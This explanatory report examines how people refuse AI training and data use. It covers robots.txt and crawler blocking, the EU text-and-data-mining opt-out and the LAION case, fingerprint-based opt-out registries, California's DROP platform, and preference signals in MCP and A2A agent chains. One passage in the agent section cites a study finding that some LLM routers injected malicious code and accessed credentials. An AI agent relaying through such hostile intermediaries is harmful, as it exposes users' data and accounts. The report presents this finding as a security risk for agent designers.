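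Website owners can block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, as well as AI companies' crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites on 25 November 2026 and obtained a robots.txt file from 6,368 of them. Of these, 17.8% blocked CCBot and 16.8% blocked GPTBot. A site that blocks CCBot now can't take back copies the crawler has already made.

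Studies of crawler behaviour would also miss text that a company buys from a commercial scraper. The company's own crawler can obey every signal while the company trains its model on pages whose owners opted out. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover all the data a developer trains on, whatever its source. European law comes closer to such a rule than robots.txt does.

### The European opt-out

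European copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work, and compiling a training set involves copying. The 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. For online content, the directive gives machine-readable means as the example of a proper reservation.

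So the illustrator's refusal can have a legal effect in Europe that a mere request would not. If her reservation is valid, a developer that copies her drawings for training needs her permission or another exception. One exception covers scientific research, and she cannot opt out of it.

Copyright usually applies only where the copying happens, and many companies train their models outside Europe. But the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and following these reservations (Article 53(1)(c)). The Act provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

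The Act does not list the formats that count, but a voluntary code of practice for these companies fills in some of the detail. In Measure 1.3, signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* explains that they also promise to follow protocols adopted by standards bodies, and widely used ones that have been "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. Because the measure is about crawling, it does less to address archives that others have already collected.

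The European Commission has been trying to compile the list of agreed protocols. Its consultation assessed seven protocols, and *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, by the picture agency association CEPIC, reports strong disagreement. The Commission planned two workshops to settle the matter, but participants disagreed at the first, in June 2026, and it postponed the second. The Commission does not appear to have published the list since. On 19 October, Creative Commons still complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was no agreed standard and that companies did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. In March, the European Parliament voted for what Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright* (2026) calls a permanent fix, but this kind of vote does not change the directive.

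### What counts as machine-readable

Until the Commission produces a list, courts have to decide which refusals are good enough. In the leading case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit association behind the list of pictures, over a photograph he had put online through a stock picture agency. The agency's website prohibited access by bots and similar software. LAION downloaded the photograph in 2021 to check that it matched its description, then added the link and the description to its dataset.

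The Hamburg appeal court rejected his claim on 10 December 2025. It held that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can act on it. González Otero's *AI and copyright* explains this to mean that software can detect the reservation and apply it without human interpretation. The agency's prohibition did not qualify because it was an ordinary sentence written for people to read. A refusal in robots.txt would have had a much better chance.

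The judges assessed what software could do in 2021, when LAION made its copy. Language models have since become very good at reading terms of use, and a company that sells one would have trouble arguing that its software cannot understand "no bots". González Otero gives the best reason for keeping the stricter reading. If compliance depends on how a language model interprets a sentence, two developers may reach different conclusions about the same page, and nobody can verify that either of them complied. That argument is strong for long or ambiguous terms but weaker for a plain one-line refusal, which is what many small site owners would write.

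Courts elsewhere have not all agreed with the Hamburg court. González Otero compares a Dutch case, in which the court also asked whether software could detect and process the reservation, with a Danish one, in which the court accepted a policy published as text on a web page. The illustrator's written notice might therefore protect her in Copenhagen but not in Hamburg, though the same directive applies in both. A shared vocabulary would help. LAION itself argued for one in the appeal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, whose author also edits the IETF's vocabulary draft.

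Kneschke took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). An AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* adds that the judges may have to refer questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. A referral would leave the Hamburg reading in doubt for much longer.

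The EU's Court of Justice already has one case about generative AI, C-250/25, but the court may say little about opt-outs when it rules. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advises the court on the case, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training because he saw no evidence that Google had trained on the articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In case the court disagrees, he also discussed training, partly in provisional terms, and said that the data mining exception generally covers it. If the court adopts that view, the opt-out will be the main protection European authors have against training.

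His advice on grounding, where a chatbot retrieves articles to answer questions, is more favourable to publishers. Grounding can infringe press publishers' rights, for example when the answers let readers skip the article or when the chatbot scrapes past a paywall (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Facts remain free for anyone to use. The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

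Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that the advice takes for granted that publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. The objection applies to any opt-out. A right to refuse grounding does little for a newspaper that would lose many of its readers by using it.

### The United States

American law has no equivalent of the European opt-out. Developers that train on copyrighted work without permission usually rely on fair use, under which a court weighs factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with Anthropic and Meta on training with books, each on the facts of the case. Neither decision depended on a refusal posted on a website, so they don't settle what legal effect such a refusal has.

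Kim and colleagues describe robots.txt as not legally binding, but *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises work by other researchers who argue that violating it may still have legal consequences. For instance, a publisher might use an ignored refusal as evidence that a company knew it had no permission. Such consequences are much less certain than they would be under a statute requiring companies to follow the signal.

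US states may not be able to repeat what California did for Global Privacy Control. They can pass privacy laws, but copyright is a federal matter, and a state law that let authors refuse training could conflict with federal law. European rules may help American authors indirectly. A company usually trains one model for all its markets, and may find filtering refused pages out of the training data once simpler than building a separate model for Europe.

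### Blocking by network providers

A site owner can also block crawlers. Cloudflare can refuse a request before it reaches the owner's server, whether or not the crawler's operator follows robots.txt. Since July 2026 it has sorted AI bots into three categories: search, agents acting for a person in real time, and training. The owner chooses a policy for each category, and Cloudflare keeps the list of bots up to date.

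In August Cloudflare announced a feature that copies a site owner's firewall policy into robots.txt. Previously the file could disallow a crawler that the firewall admitted, and Cloudflare says some operators treated the inconsistency as a reason to ignore the file. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reports that the feature is also available on free plans. It sets rules by category rather than by company, so a publisher that has a special agreement with one AI company has to turn it off and edit the file by hand.

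Crawlers that collect pages for both search and training are the hardest to deal with. They make more than a third of classified crawler requests, according to *terms.txt*, and blocking one to prevent training may also remove a site from search results. Cloudflare now offers a setting that refuses training but lets such a crawler in for search if its operator meets four disclosure conditions. If the operator doesn't, Cloudflare blocks the crawler on sites that have refused training. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs when the setting appeared, and that support from Bing was pending. A company that wants to keep its search engine complete therefore has a practical reason to cooperate, even without legislation.

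Cloudflare has also made refusal of training the default for sites that carry advertising. Because few owners change any setting, this may alter more robots.txt files than years of advice to publishers. But developers may object that a default does not express the owner's choice, as advertisers did when Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default in its browser in 2012. European law requires the rightsholder to reserve the right expressly, and a developer could argue that a network provider's default does not do so.

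Blocking works only against bots that the network can recognise. Kim and colleagues point out that scrapers can change their internet addresses, and that AI can now solve the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines. When DataDome, which sells protection against bots, sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, 65.3% let all ten through and only 2.4% were fully protected (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

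A badly configured block can undo a site's refusal of AI crawlers. AnswerIndex found 715 popular sites whose servers would not let its software read robots.txt. Under the official standard, a crawler that receives this kind of error may treat the site as having no rules, so a crawler that the firewall fails to stop could copy the whole site and still comply. AnswerIndex had first counted these sites as blocking every AI crawler, and correcting this lowered the reported share of sites blocking GPTBot from 25.2% to 16.8%.

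Wide blocking also hurts people outside the dispute. *terms.txt* cites research on large training collections, which found that restrictions on AI crawlers grew within a year from almost none of the text to more than 5%, and to over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. The researchers warned that publishers who react to commercial crawlers also shut out archives and academics. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) shows that the trend has continued, with some publishers now disallowing all bots by default. *LAION Round 2* also warns that if network providers control access, they may become intermediaries who charge for each visit to what used to be the open web.

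### Voluntary or mandatory standards

Technology companies want the EU to leave the choice of formats to international standards bodies. The Disruptive Competition Project, which belongs to an industry trade association, makes the most detailed case for this, and its technical criticisms are often good. Under the TDM Reservation Protocol, a site could reserve all data mining rights while its robots.txt admits GPTBot, and a crawler would have no clear way to tell which statement the owner meant. Metadata embedded in a picture identifies the camera or software that signed it but does not prove who owns the copyright. Anyone can alter this metadata, and many platforms remove it when they compress a file. If the Commission required developers to follow such formats, developers would have to resolve the contradictions, and authors might gain little.

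The Project concludes that only robots.txt is mature enough, and that the EU should support the IETF's work to extend it. It also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of its workshops. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, defends the opt-out as a compromise between requiring a licence for every work and giving authors no say. But it adds that an opt-out works only with clear criteria for a valid refusal and standardised, machine-readable ways to refuse. Meta has not yet committed to the training token, the closest thing to such a standard.

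Supporters of embedded metadata can accept most of the technical criticism of it. But if the law recognises only robots.txt, large publishers will have an effective opt-out, while an illustrator will have none for the sketches she posts on Instagram. González Otero warns of this problem with any standard based on websites alone. The weaknesses of embedded metadata are a reason to improve it or find something else that follows a file, such as a central registry, rather than leave her without an opt-out.

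Waiting for consensus favours AI developers, because until the IETF group agrees, they can go on training on every page that lacks a signal they recognise. The group has already missed its original timetable, and the companies that would have to comply are among those whose agreement it needs.

Voluntary standards and law are less opposed than the industry suggests. Publishers, browser makers and civil society groups supported Global Privacy Control as a format, and California then required businesses to honour it. Europe could likewise require companies to honour whatever format the IETF agrees on, or the token if the large companies adopt it first. Engineers would still write the format, and a company that ignored it would risk a fine.

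Even if developers were obliged to honour the format, someone would still need to check what goes into their training sets. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and Creative Commons has asked the Commission to develop best practices for these summaries. The illustrator could learn from a good summary that a developer used Common Crawl, but probably not whether the developer's copy included her drawings.

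## What can a central registry do that a signal on a web page cannot?

If a fan reposts one of the illustrator's drawings on a forum, the robots.txt file on the illustrator's site doesn't cover that copy, and she may never learn it exists. Open Future (2024) calls robots.txt a location-based method because it governs the files at a certain address, whereas a unit-based method governs a particular work wherever copies of it appear.

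One unit-based method is to put a label inside the file, but platforms can remove it. Spawning, a start-up that built opt-out tools, reports in *One Size Does Not Fit All* that X and Pinterest deleted C2PA metadata from pictures that users posted. A label that survives can become outdated. If the illustrator sells the rights to a drawing and the buyer welcomes AI training, every older copy still carries her refusal. The Disruptive Competition Project points out that copies of the same picture can then carry conflicting labels.

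A registry keeps the preference in a database, so nobody can strip it from a copy of the work. A developer who has a copy can find the right record using a content fingerprint, which is a code that software computes from the file's content. Two people with copies of the same drawing get the same or nearly the same code without contacting each other.

A registry of fingerprints can also save a great deal of work. The 1,000 people would create 1,000 records instead of sending 500,000 notices to cover ten copies each, and the 50 developers would consult one database.

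### The European Commission's study

In 2025 the European Commission hired the consultancies Capgemini and Visionary Analytics to study whether the EU could run a central registry for opt-outs from text and data mining. The tender notice, *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (European Commission, 2025), lists the contract's value as €300,000. The consultants did desk research, interviewed rightsholders and AI developers, ran a survey and held a workshop. They concluded that a registry was feasible and recommended a pilot before any wider launch, according to *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 14 July 2026).

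Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* quotes a study that describes present opt-out methods as "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented" and often ineffective. The researchers expect a registry to help most where a file's metadata is missing or unreliable. It would complement robots.txt, embedded labels and existing identifiers such as the ISBN for books, and rightsholders could choose whichever suited them. These conclusions are reasonable, but they are based on interviews and documents, which can't measure how many files a registry would match wrongly at the scale of the web.

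Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes how the system would work. To opt out, the illustrator would:

1. compute the fingerprint of her drawing;
2. create a record in the registry;
3. state in the record that she opts out.

She could do the first step in her web browser, without uploading the drawing to anyone. A publisher with a large catalogue could send its records in bulk.

A developer that found the drawing on the fan's forum would download the file, compute its fingerprint and look it up in the registry. If the registry returned an opt-out, the developer would leave the drawing out of its training set. The developer wouldn't need to know who drew the picture or where the original was.

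The developer can check the registry again whenever it likes, even for an archive that someone else collected years ago, whereas a crawler reads robots.txt around the time it fetches a page. If the illustrator changes her mind, she edits one record, and the new preference applies to every copy that a developer checks from then on. Her edit can't remove the drawing from a model already trained on it.

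The main drawback is that the developer must download the file before it can compute a fingerprint. The host pays for the download even if the developer then discards the file, and Spawning estimates that this traffic can cost large hosts thousands of dollars a month. In the German case against LAION, the presiding judge also treated a download as a copy, so a developer that learns of an opt-out only after downloading may already have made a copy it had no right to make. The consultants therefore describe a second kind of check, in which whole websites register an opt-out and developers exclude them before crawling. This would save the host the cost of the download, but it is another location-based method, so it doesn't help with the copy on the forum.

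### How the fingerprint works

The consultants chose the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard that the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2024. An ISCC combines several shorter codes, or layers, which respond differently to changes in a file. The table shows what happens if the fan converts the illustrator's drawing from PNG to JPEG before posting it.

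| Layer | What software computes it from | After conversion to JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-code | The title and other descriptive details, where available | The same, if the title is the same |
| Semantic-code | The meaning of the content | Should remain similar |
| Content-code | What the picture looks like, or what a text or recording contains | Almost the same |
| Data-code | The file's raw bytes, so that files with many bytes in common get similar codes | Very different |
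| Instance-code | The exact bytes | Completely different |

The instance-code confirms that two files are identical, but changing a single byte produces a new code. The data-code tolerates small changes to the bytes, so it stays nearly the same if a platform removes a label from the file and leaves the picture data alone. For a drawing that people have resized, compressed and reposted, the developer has to rely mainly on the content-code.

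To compute a picture's content-code, the software converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. It then measures the broad pattern of light and dark in 64 ways and records whether each measurement is above or below the median, which gives a string of 64 ones and zeros. Fine detail and colour hardly affect the code, so a compressed copy of the drawing might differ from the original in only three of the 64 positions. Two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half of them.

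According to Wolters Kluwer, the code can still identify a work after changes of format, compression, cropping and minor edits. This is probably right for light cropping. But if someone crops a drawing of a forest to just the fox, the pattern of light and dark changes, and the codes may no longer match. Mirroring the picture can also defeat the comparison. So although nobody can remove a fingerprint from a file, someone who wants to avoid a match can alter the file until its fingerprint changes.

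Matching text has its own difficulties. A code for a whole novel won't match a blog post that quotes three paragraphs of it. A newspaper article on the web is surrounded by menus and advertisements, and the publisher and the developer must strip these away in the same way for their codes to match. A translation shares almost no wording with the original, so only a code based on meaning could connect them.

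The ISCC also can't identify style. A new picture in the illustrator's style has its own fingerprint, whether a person or a model made it. She therefore needs another way to express her wish that no model imitate living artists.

### What matching errors would cost

Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's trade association, calls the ISCC's matching outdated and prone to collisions, in which unrelated works get matching codes. It warns that even modest error rates would lead to "massive false positives/negatives" across the web, but doesn't give an error rate.

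If developers checked 10 billion files and the system produced one false match per million, they would wrongly exclude 10,000 files. If 100 million of the 10 billion files were copies of opted-out works and the system missed 5% of them, 5 million copies would get through.

False matches do little harm when fingerprints are used to filter AI training data. A developer that loses 10,000 files out of 10 billion would not notice, and few of the people who made those files would mind. False matches matter far more when a platform uses fingerprints to block uploads, because each one may take down somebody's post. For AI training, missed copies are the bigger problem. If 20 copies of the illustrator's drawing are online and the system has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Still, models are more likely to reproduce pictures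 that appear many times in their training data, so removing 19 of the 20 copies would help her.

A developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. It has to choose how many of the 64 positions may differ before two codes no longer count as a match, and Bitkom rightly complains that nobody has defined this threshold. The choice matters a great deal, because the developer compares each file with every entry in the registry. Imagine a registry of 100 million works, and treat the codes of unrelated pictures as 64 tosses of a coin:

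| Positions that may differ | Chance that two unrelated pictures match | Share of files that falsely match some entry |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 3.6 billion | about 1 in 36 |
| 4 | 1 in 27 trillion | about 1 in 270,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 420 trillion | about 1 in 4 million |

For one false match per million files, the developer could therefore allow only three differences, and would miss any copy edited more heavily than that. Real pictures would produce more false matches than coin tosses, because many logos, charts and scanned pages look alike once software has shrunk them. Longer codes, which the standard permits, and a second check on likely matches would both help. Bitkom's objection is a good reason to measure error rates in the pilot and agree on a threshold before developers have to rely on the system. It is a weaker reason to give up on fingerprints, because a location-based signal misses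 every copy outside the owner's site.

### Who would run the registry?

At a conference in September 2026, a Commission official presented the recommended design and announced a pilot with the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), the agency that registers EU trademarks. McCarthy (2026), in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*, describes the design as a hybrid in which national bodies and collecting societies, which manage copyrights for their members, would take in the records, and the EUIPO would run a central service that finds the record for a given fingerprint. The illustrator could register through her collecting society, and a developer would still need to query only one service.

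The EUIPO is also considering a broader system with the working name CopyrightView. It would connect Europe's hundreds of existing rights databases while letting their operators keep authority over their own records. Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO’s Metadata Mapping Study* reports broad support for the idea, provided the system doesn't duplicate those databases in a central one. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* describes the ISCC as the common key these databases lack. Anyone can compute the code from the work, so the operators don't first have to agree on who issues identifiers.

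*From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) goes further and proposes many independent registries that share their records through a common protocol. Keller and Posth argue that the organisations closest to the works are best placed to verify claims and correct errors. The EUIPO would set standards, certify registries and combine their records into one authoritative view. Posth represents Liccium, a company that builds tools on the ISCC, so the authors are not neutral, but they have run a registry of this kind.

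*CommonsDB Feasibility Study (Part 1)* (Keller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CommonsDB as a prototype registry funded by the Commission. The pilot recorded more than 6.5 million works in 18 months, against a target of five million. It covers works in the public domain and under open licences, so developers can look up what they may use. Five suppliers, including the Rijksmuseum and the National Gallery of Denmark, provided the records. The pilot is good evidence that a registry can store and distribute millions of fingerprints. It is much weaker evidence that a registry can handle disputes, because museums that declare old paintings free to use have little reason to lie and few rivals to contradict them.

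An opt-out registry would attract more doubtful claims. In CommonsDB, each supplier signs its declarations with a digital certificate, which proves who made the declaration but not that the signer owns the work. The Commission's consultants describe procedures for complaints and disputes, but the registry would not rule on ownership, so if the illustrator and a stranger both claimed a drawing, they might still end up in court.

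Until someone settled the dispute, a developer could follow Keller and Thomson's default rule, under which any refusal wins. This would stop a stranger from cancelling the illustrator's opt-out by registering a false permission. But anyone could keep a work out of training sets, even a public-domain painting, by registering a false refusal. A museum's entry in CommonsDB wouldn't help, because the refusal would override it. For such cases the registry needs staff who can remove an entry quickly, and their cost is easy to overlook when a pilot has only trustworthy suppliers.

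The Commission's study includes cost scenarios and options for governance, but Keller and Posth note that it leaves open how the system should be governed. STM, the trade association of academic publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would still not ensure that AI companies comply. By contrast, Creative Commons, which wants to protect both creators and open access to knowledge, asked the Commission in October to develop a standard and an EU registry. The Commission is considering its next steps in light of the study and the EUIPO's work, according to *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a summary by OPI, the Greek copyright body.

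### What became of the Do Not Train Registry

Several years before the Commission's study, Spawning launched a private Do Not Train Registry, to which creators could add works in three ways. The owner of a website could register the whole domain by sending an email from an official address there, which also covered anything she published on it later. An artist could search the LAION-5B list of pictures through the site Have I Been Trained and select her own work. For anything else, she could install a browser extension and mark a picture wherever she found it.

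The last two methods worked for pictures on other people's sites, but the artist had to find each copy herself. Spawning recommended the extension only for cleaning up stray works. The company compared opt-out methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

Spawning also gave developers a software package that checked the registry and several other signals. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, agreed to honour the registry, according to the campaign group TCAI. Creators submitted several million entries.

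Open Future's *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the registry was no longer publicly accessible and did not appear to be maintained. A catalogue entry titled *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* lists the registry's website as under maintenance. Creators who relied on it now have to repeat their refusals elsewhere, and some may not know that it has closed. A robots.txt file has its own faults, but it stays in place as long as the owner's website does.

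Bitkom had already complained about outages and called a central registry a "single point of failure". It also objected that Spawning did not properly check who owned a registered work, and that looking up items one by one was too slow for web-scale collections. The delay depends on how many lookups a developer runs at once. If each took a twentieth of a second, 10 billion lookups would take about 16 years one at a time, or about six days with a thousand running at once.

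CommonsDB avoids most of this delay by letting heavy users keep a synchronised copy of the registry on their own machines. McCarthy reports a demonstration in which all 6.5 million records fitted on ordinary hardware such as a Mac mini. Developers could keep checking their copies during an outage, and other organisations could preserve the records if the operator closed. The demonstration doesn't show that local copies would work for opt-outs across the whole web, because that registry would be many times larger and searching for similar codes takes more work than searching for identical ones. A local copy also needs regular updates, or the developer will miss new refusals.

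Liccium's opt-out protocol, TDM.ai, uses the ISCC and would avoid the need to register each copy. Open Future calls it conceptually strong but noted in January that nobody had yet put it into production. Some small registries cover only a single source. Common Crawl (2025) published a list of every legal opt-out request it had received from publishers, though it has since marked the announcement as obsolete. Anyone who downloads the archive can check such a list, but publishers still have to contact every other archive separately.

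### A registry that companies must consult

California runs a similar registry for personal information. Under the state's Delete Act of 2023, residents can use the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to send one request to every registered data broker. Data brokers sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, and more than 500 have registered with the state. The platform opened to residents in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

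A resident first proves that she lives in California, through the state's identity service or an account with Login.gov, the federal sign-in system. She then enters details that brokers might have on her, such as her name, date of birth, email address and phone number. The platform converts these into hashes, which are codes that are hard to turn back into the original details. At least once every 45 days, each broker must download the lists of hashes, hash its own records in the same way and look for matches. If a broker finds a match, it must delete her data and keep deleting any new data it acquires about her.

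Matching is much easier here than with pictures, because two email addresses either match exactly or don't. But people change addresses and misspell names, so a broker may still miss some records. If a broker can't verify a request, it must at least stop selling or sharing the person's data.

The law also gives brokers a strong reason to check for deletion requests. A broker that fails to delete data can face a penalty of $200 per request per day, so ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days could cost it $6 million. Independent auditors will review compliance every three years from 2028. Brokers pay an annual fee that helps fund the system, and Europe could likewise charge AI developers for a registry so that creators don't have to pay.

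DROP covers data brokers, not AI developers as such. If the illustrator lived in California, her request would not stop a company from training on her drawings or on a web page that mentions her. It could help indirectly, since a broker that has deleted her data can no longer sell it to an AI developer. The law lets brokers keep some public records, and it does not require a company to delete data it collected directly from her, for example through its own chatbot.

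The European plan has no equivalent duty yet, because the AI Act doesn't name a database that developers must search for opt-outs. The Commission could create one by adding the registry to its list of agreed protocols, if it completes that list. Otherwise, a developer could argue that it was not obliged to search the registry, and STM's doubt about compliance would be justified.

### Burden, privacy and formalities

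Even a well-run registry leaves creators with the work of opting out. In December 2024 the British government proposed an opt-out rule and considered a "do not train" registry as one way to carry it out. Pinsent Masons reports that the government has since shelved the proposal, after respondents complained about the burden. A fingerprint registry would reduce this burden, because one record covers every copy the system can recognise. The illustrator could also register a folder of drawings at once or let her collecting society do it. But she would have to register each new drawing, and creators who had never heard of the registry would not benefit. Only a different default, such as opt-in, would remove the burden entirely.

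Privacy is harder to protect if many companies hold copies of the list. Hashing gives limited protection in California's case. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a dishonest broker could hash them all and see which ones appear on the list. The fingerprint of a drawing is safer, since nobody can reconstruct the drawing from 64 ones and zeros, but the name attached to it could reveal the artist. If an artist publishes political cartoons under a pseudonym, anyone with a copy of a cartoon could compute its fingerprint and look up who registered it.

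The Disruptive Competition Project raises a similar concern about labels inside files. C2PA's designers left out identity features because human rights groups feared for journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents. A registry can protect people's identities more easily than a label can. CommonsDB already separates its short registry records from the fuller metadata, and an opt-out registry could give developers only the fingerprint and the preference. The operator would keep the artist's name and use it only if someone disputed her claim.

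Lawyers worry, more basically, that linking copyright to registration could conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, and the convention forbids countries to make foreign authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration. Supporters of the European plan reply that registration would be voluntary, and that an author who never registered would keep her copyright and could still opt out through robots.txt or an embedded label.

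That answers the legal objection, as long as courts continue to accept the other methods. In practice, though, developers might treat the registry as complete and assume they may train on anything it doesn't list. An author whose drawings circulate on other people's sites would then have to register to make her refusal count, even if the law didn't require it. The Commission could reduce this risk by stating that a missing record is not permission and by requiring developers to check the other signals as well.

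## How can a person's instructions follow their data from one AI agent to the next?

A registry suits a drawing, which the illustrator publishes once and other people may copy for years. But when she gives her passport number and travel dates to one AI agent for one trip, that agent may pass them to several others within seconds. An instruction about this data is most useful if it arrives with the data.

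A web browser can attach an instruction to every request it sends, but the illustrator's software has much less control over a trip. In the booking chain that Kochar and colleagues describe:

1. the orchestrator reads her calendar;
2. the orchestrator finds a software travel agent and hands it the booking;
3. the travel agent makes the reservation through a booking system;
4. the travel agent sends her name and dates to a hotel's agent.

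The orchestrator writes only the messages in the first two steps. The hotel learns of her preferences only if the travel agent copies them into its own message. If every agent passes on a preference nine times out of ten, the preference gets through three hand-offs about 73% of the time (0.9³) and six about 53%.

Other companies may handle the data on the way. Routers such as OpenRouter forward an agent's prompts to whichever model provider is cheaper, faster or available, and they can read what they forward. A provider's promise not to keep prompts doesn't cover a router's own logs. Kochar and colleagues cite a test in which Hanzhi Liu and others found that, of 428 routers, nine injected malicious code and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. Most of the tested routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the rates may not hold for better-known services.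 Kochar and colleagues recommend that agents avoid any router whose stated data practices conflict with the user's preferences, even if the task takes longer.

### What the agents' messages can carry

The agents in this chain use two message formats. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI models with tools and data, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents find and talk to each other (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, 2025). The illustrator's orchestrator reads her calendar through MCP and hands over the booking through A2A.

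An MCP request names a tool, supplies its inputs and includes a block called "_meta" for additional information. Since the July release described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server must handle each request without relying on anything an agent sent earlier. An agent therefore has to include the illustrator's preferences in the "_meta" block of every call, much as a browser does with its requests, rather than announce them once at the start of a session.

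Developers can add their own entries to "_meta" as long as they use a prefix of their own. The orchestrator might send this invented one with its request to the booking system:

```
"_meta": {
  "com.example/preferences": { "train-ai": "n", "marketing": "n" }
}
```

A server that doesn't recognize the entry has no reason to act on it. The Model Context Protocol documentation reserves certain names for the protocol itself, but none for a user's preferences. It also warns that the sender supplies its own name in these messages and the protocol doesn't verify it.

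Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) requires the application that the user deals with to get her explicit consent before exposing her data to a server, and forbids it from sending the data elsewhere without consent. But the protocol can't enforce these rules, and they bind the application at the start of the chain, not a booking system at the other end that already has her dates.

A2A gives agents more room to negotiate. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do, usually at a fixed address on its website. Anyone can design an extension to the protocol, and each card lists the extensions its agent supports. Another agent can ask to use one and put the extra data in the message's metadata. According to the A2A documentation, the receiving agent may ignore extensions it doesn't support, and its reply should list the ones it activated.

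This procedure favours the recipient. The hotel's agent can require an extension and turn away anyone who doesn't use it, but the illustrator's side has no equivalent power. If the travel agent sends her name in the same message as a request to use a privacy extension, the hotel already has her name by the time the reply shows whether the extension is in use. The travel agent would do better to read the card first and choose a hotel that supports the extension, though it would still be relying on the hotel's own description. A2A's *Extensions* suggests that a card could include details of an agent's compliance with European privacy law, which would be self-declared, like the privacy practices in P3P.

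Some instructions also depend on the purpose of a request, which the messages don't include. The illustrator wants to share her passport details only with companies that need them for the booking. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds open-source infrastructure for agents, points out that an A2A task carries no declared intent. Software can detect that the hotel's agent is requesting a passport number, but no standard field indicates whether the number is for check-in or a loyalty scheme. If the illustrator explained her wishes to the orchestrator in conversation, that explanation may also get lost. A single agent has the earlier conversation in memory, but when specialised agents split the work, that context has to be maintained from one to the next, as Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* explains.

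### Five kinds of instruction

A standard field would need an agreed list of things people can ask for. Kochar and colleagues drew their list from privacy laws, studies of existing opt-outs and the settings companies already offer. They limited it to preferences that a law or software could enforce.

| Category | What the person decides | Example from the illustrator's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether a company may add an AI agent to her software, and whether it may run in the background | An update may not switch on a travel assistant in her calendar |
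| Collection | What the agent may record about her input, her behaviour and its own actions | It may not store a sentence she deleted before sending |
| Later use and sharing | Whether companies may use the data for advertising, profiling, sale or AI training, how far it may travel, and whether staff may read it | The hotel's agent may not pass her dates to an advertiser |
| Persistence | Whether the agent may stay after the task, start new activity or spread to other applications | It may not begin to watch fares for next summer |
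| Autonomy | Which decisions the agent may take alone | It must ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket |

Some choices imply others. If the illustrator forbids an agent to stay after the trip, she also forbids it to start new tasks or move into other applications. The autonomy category lets her sort decisions by how sensitive the data is, how much is at stake or whether anyone can undo the result. An agent is never allowed to state preferences on her behalf.

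The default matters more than the list of instructions. Kochar and colleagues start from data minimisation, the principle that companies should collect, use and share only the data they need. When the illustrator asks for a booking, she agrees only to the data use that the booking requires. Most of her later choices would then be permissions, such as letting the travel agent remember her favourite seat. If she does nothing, no company may train a model on her itinerary, whereas an opt-out rule would allow it until she objected.

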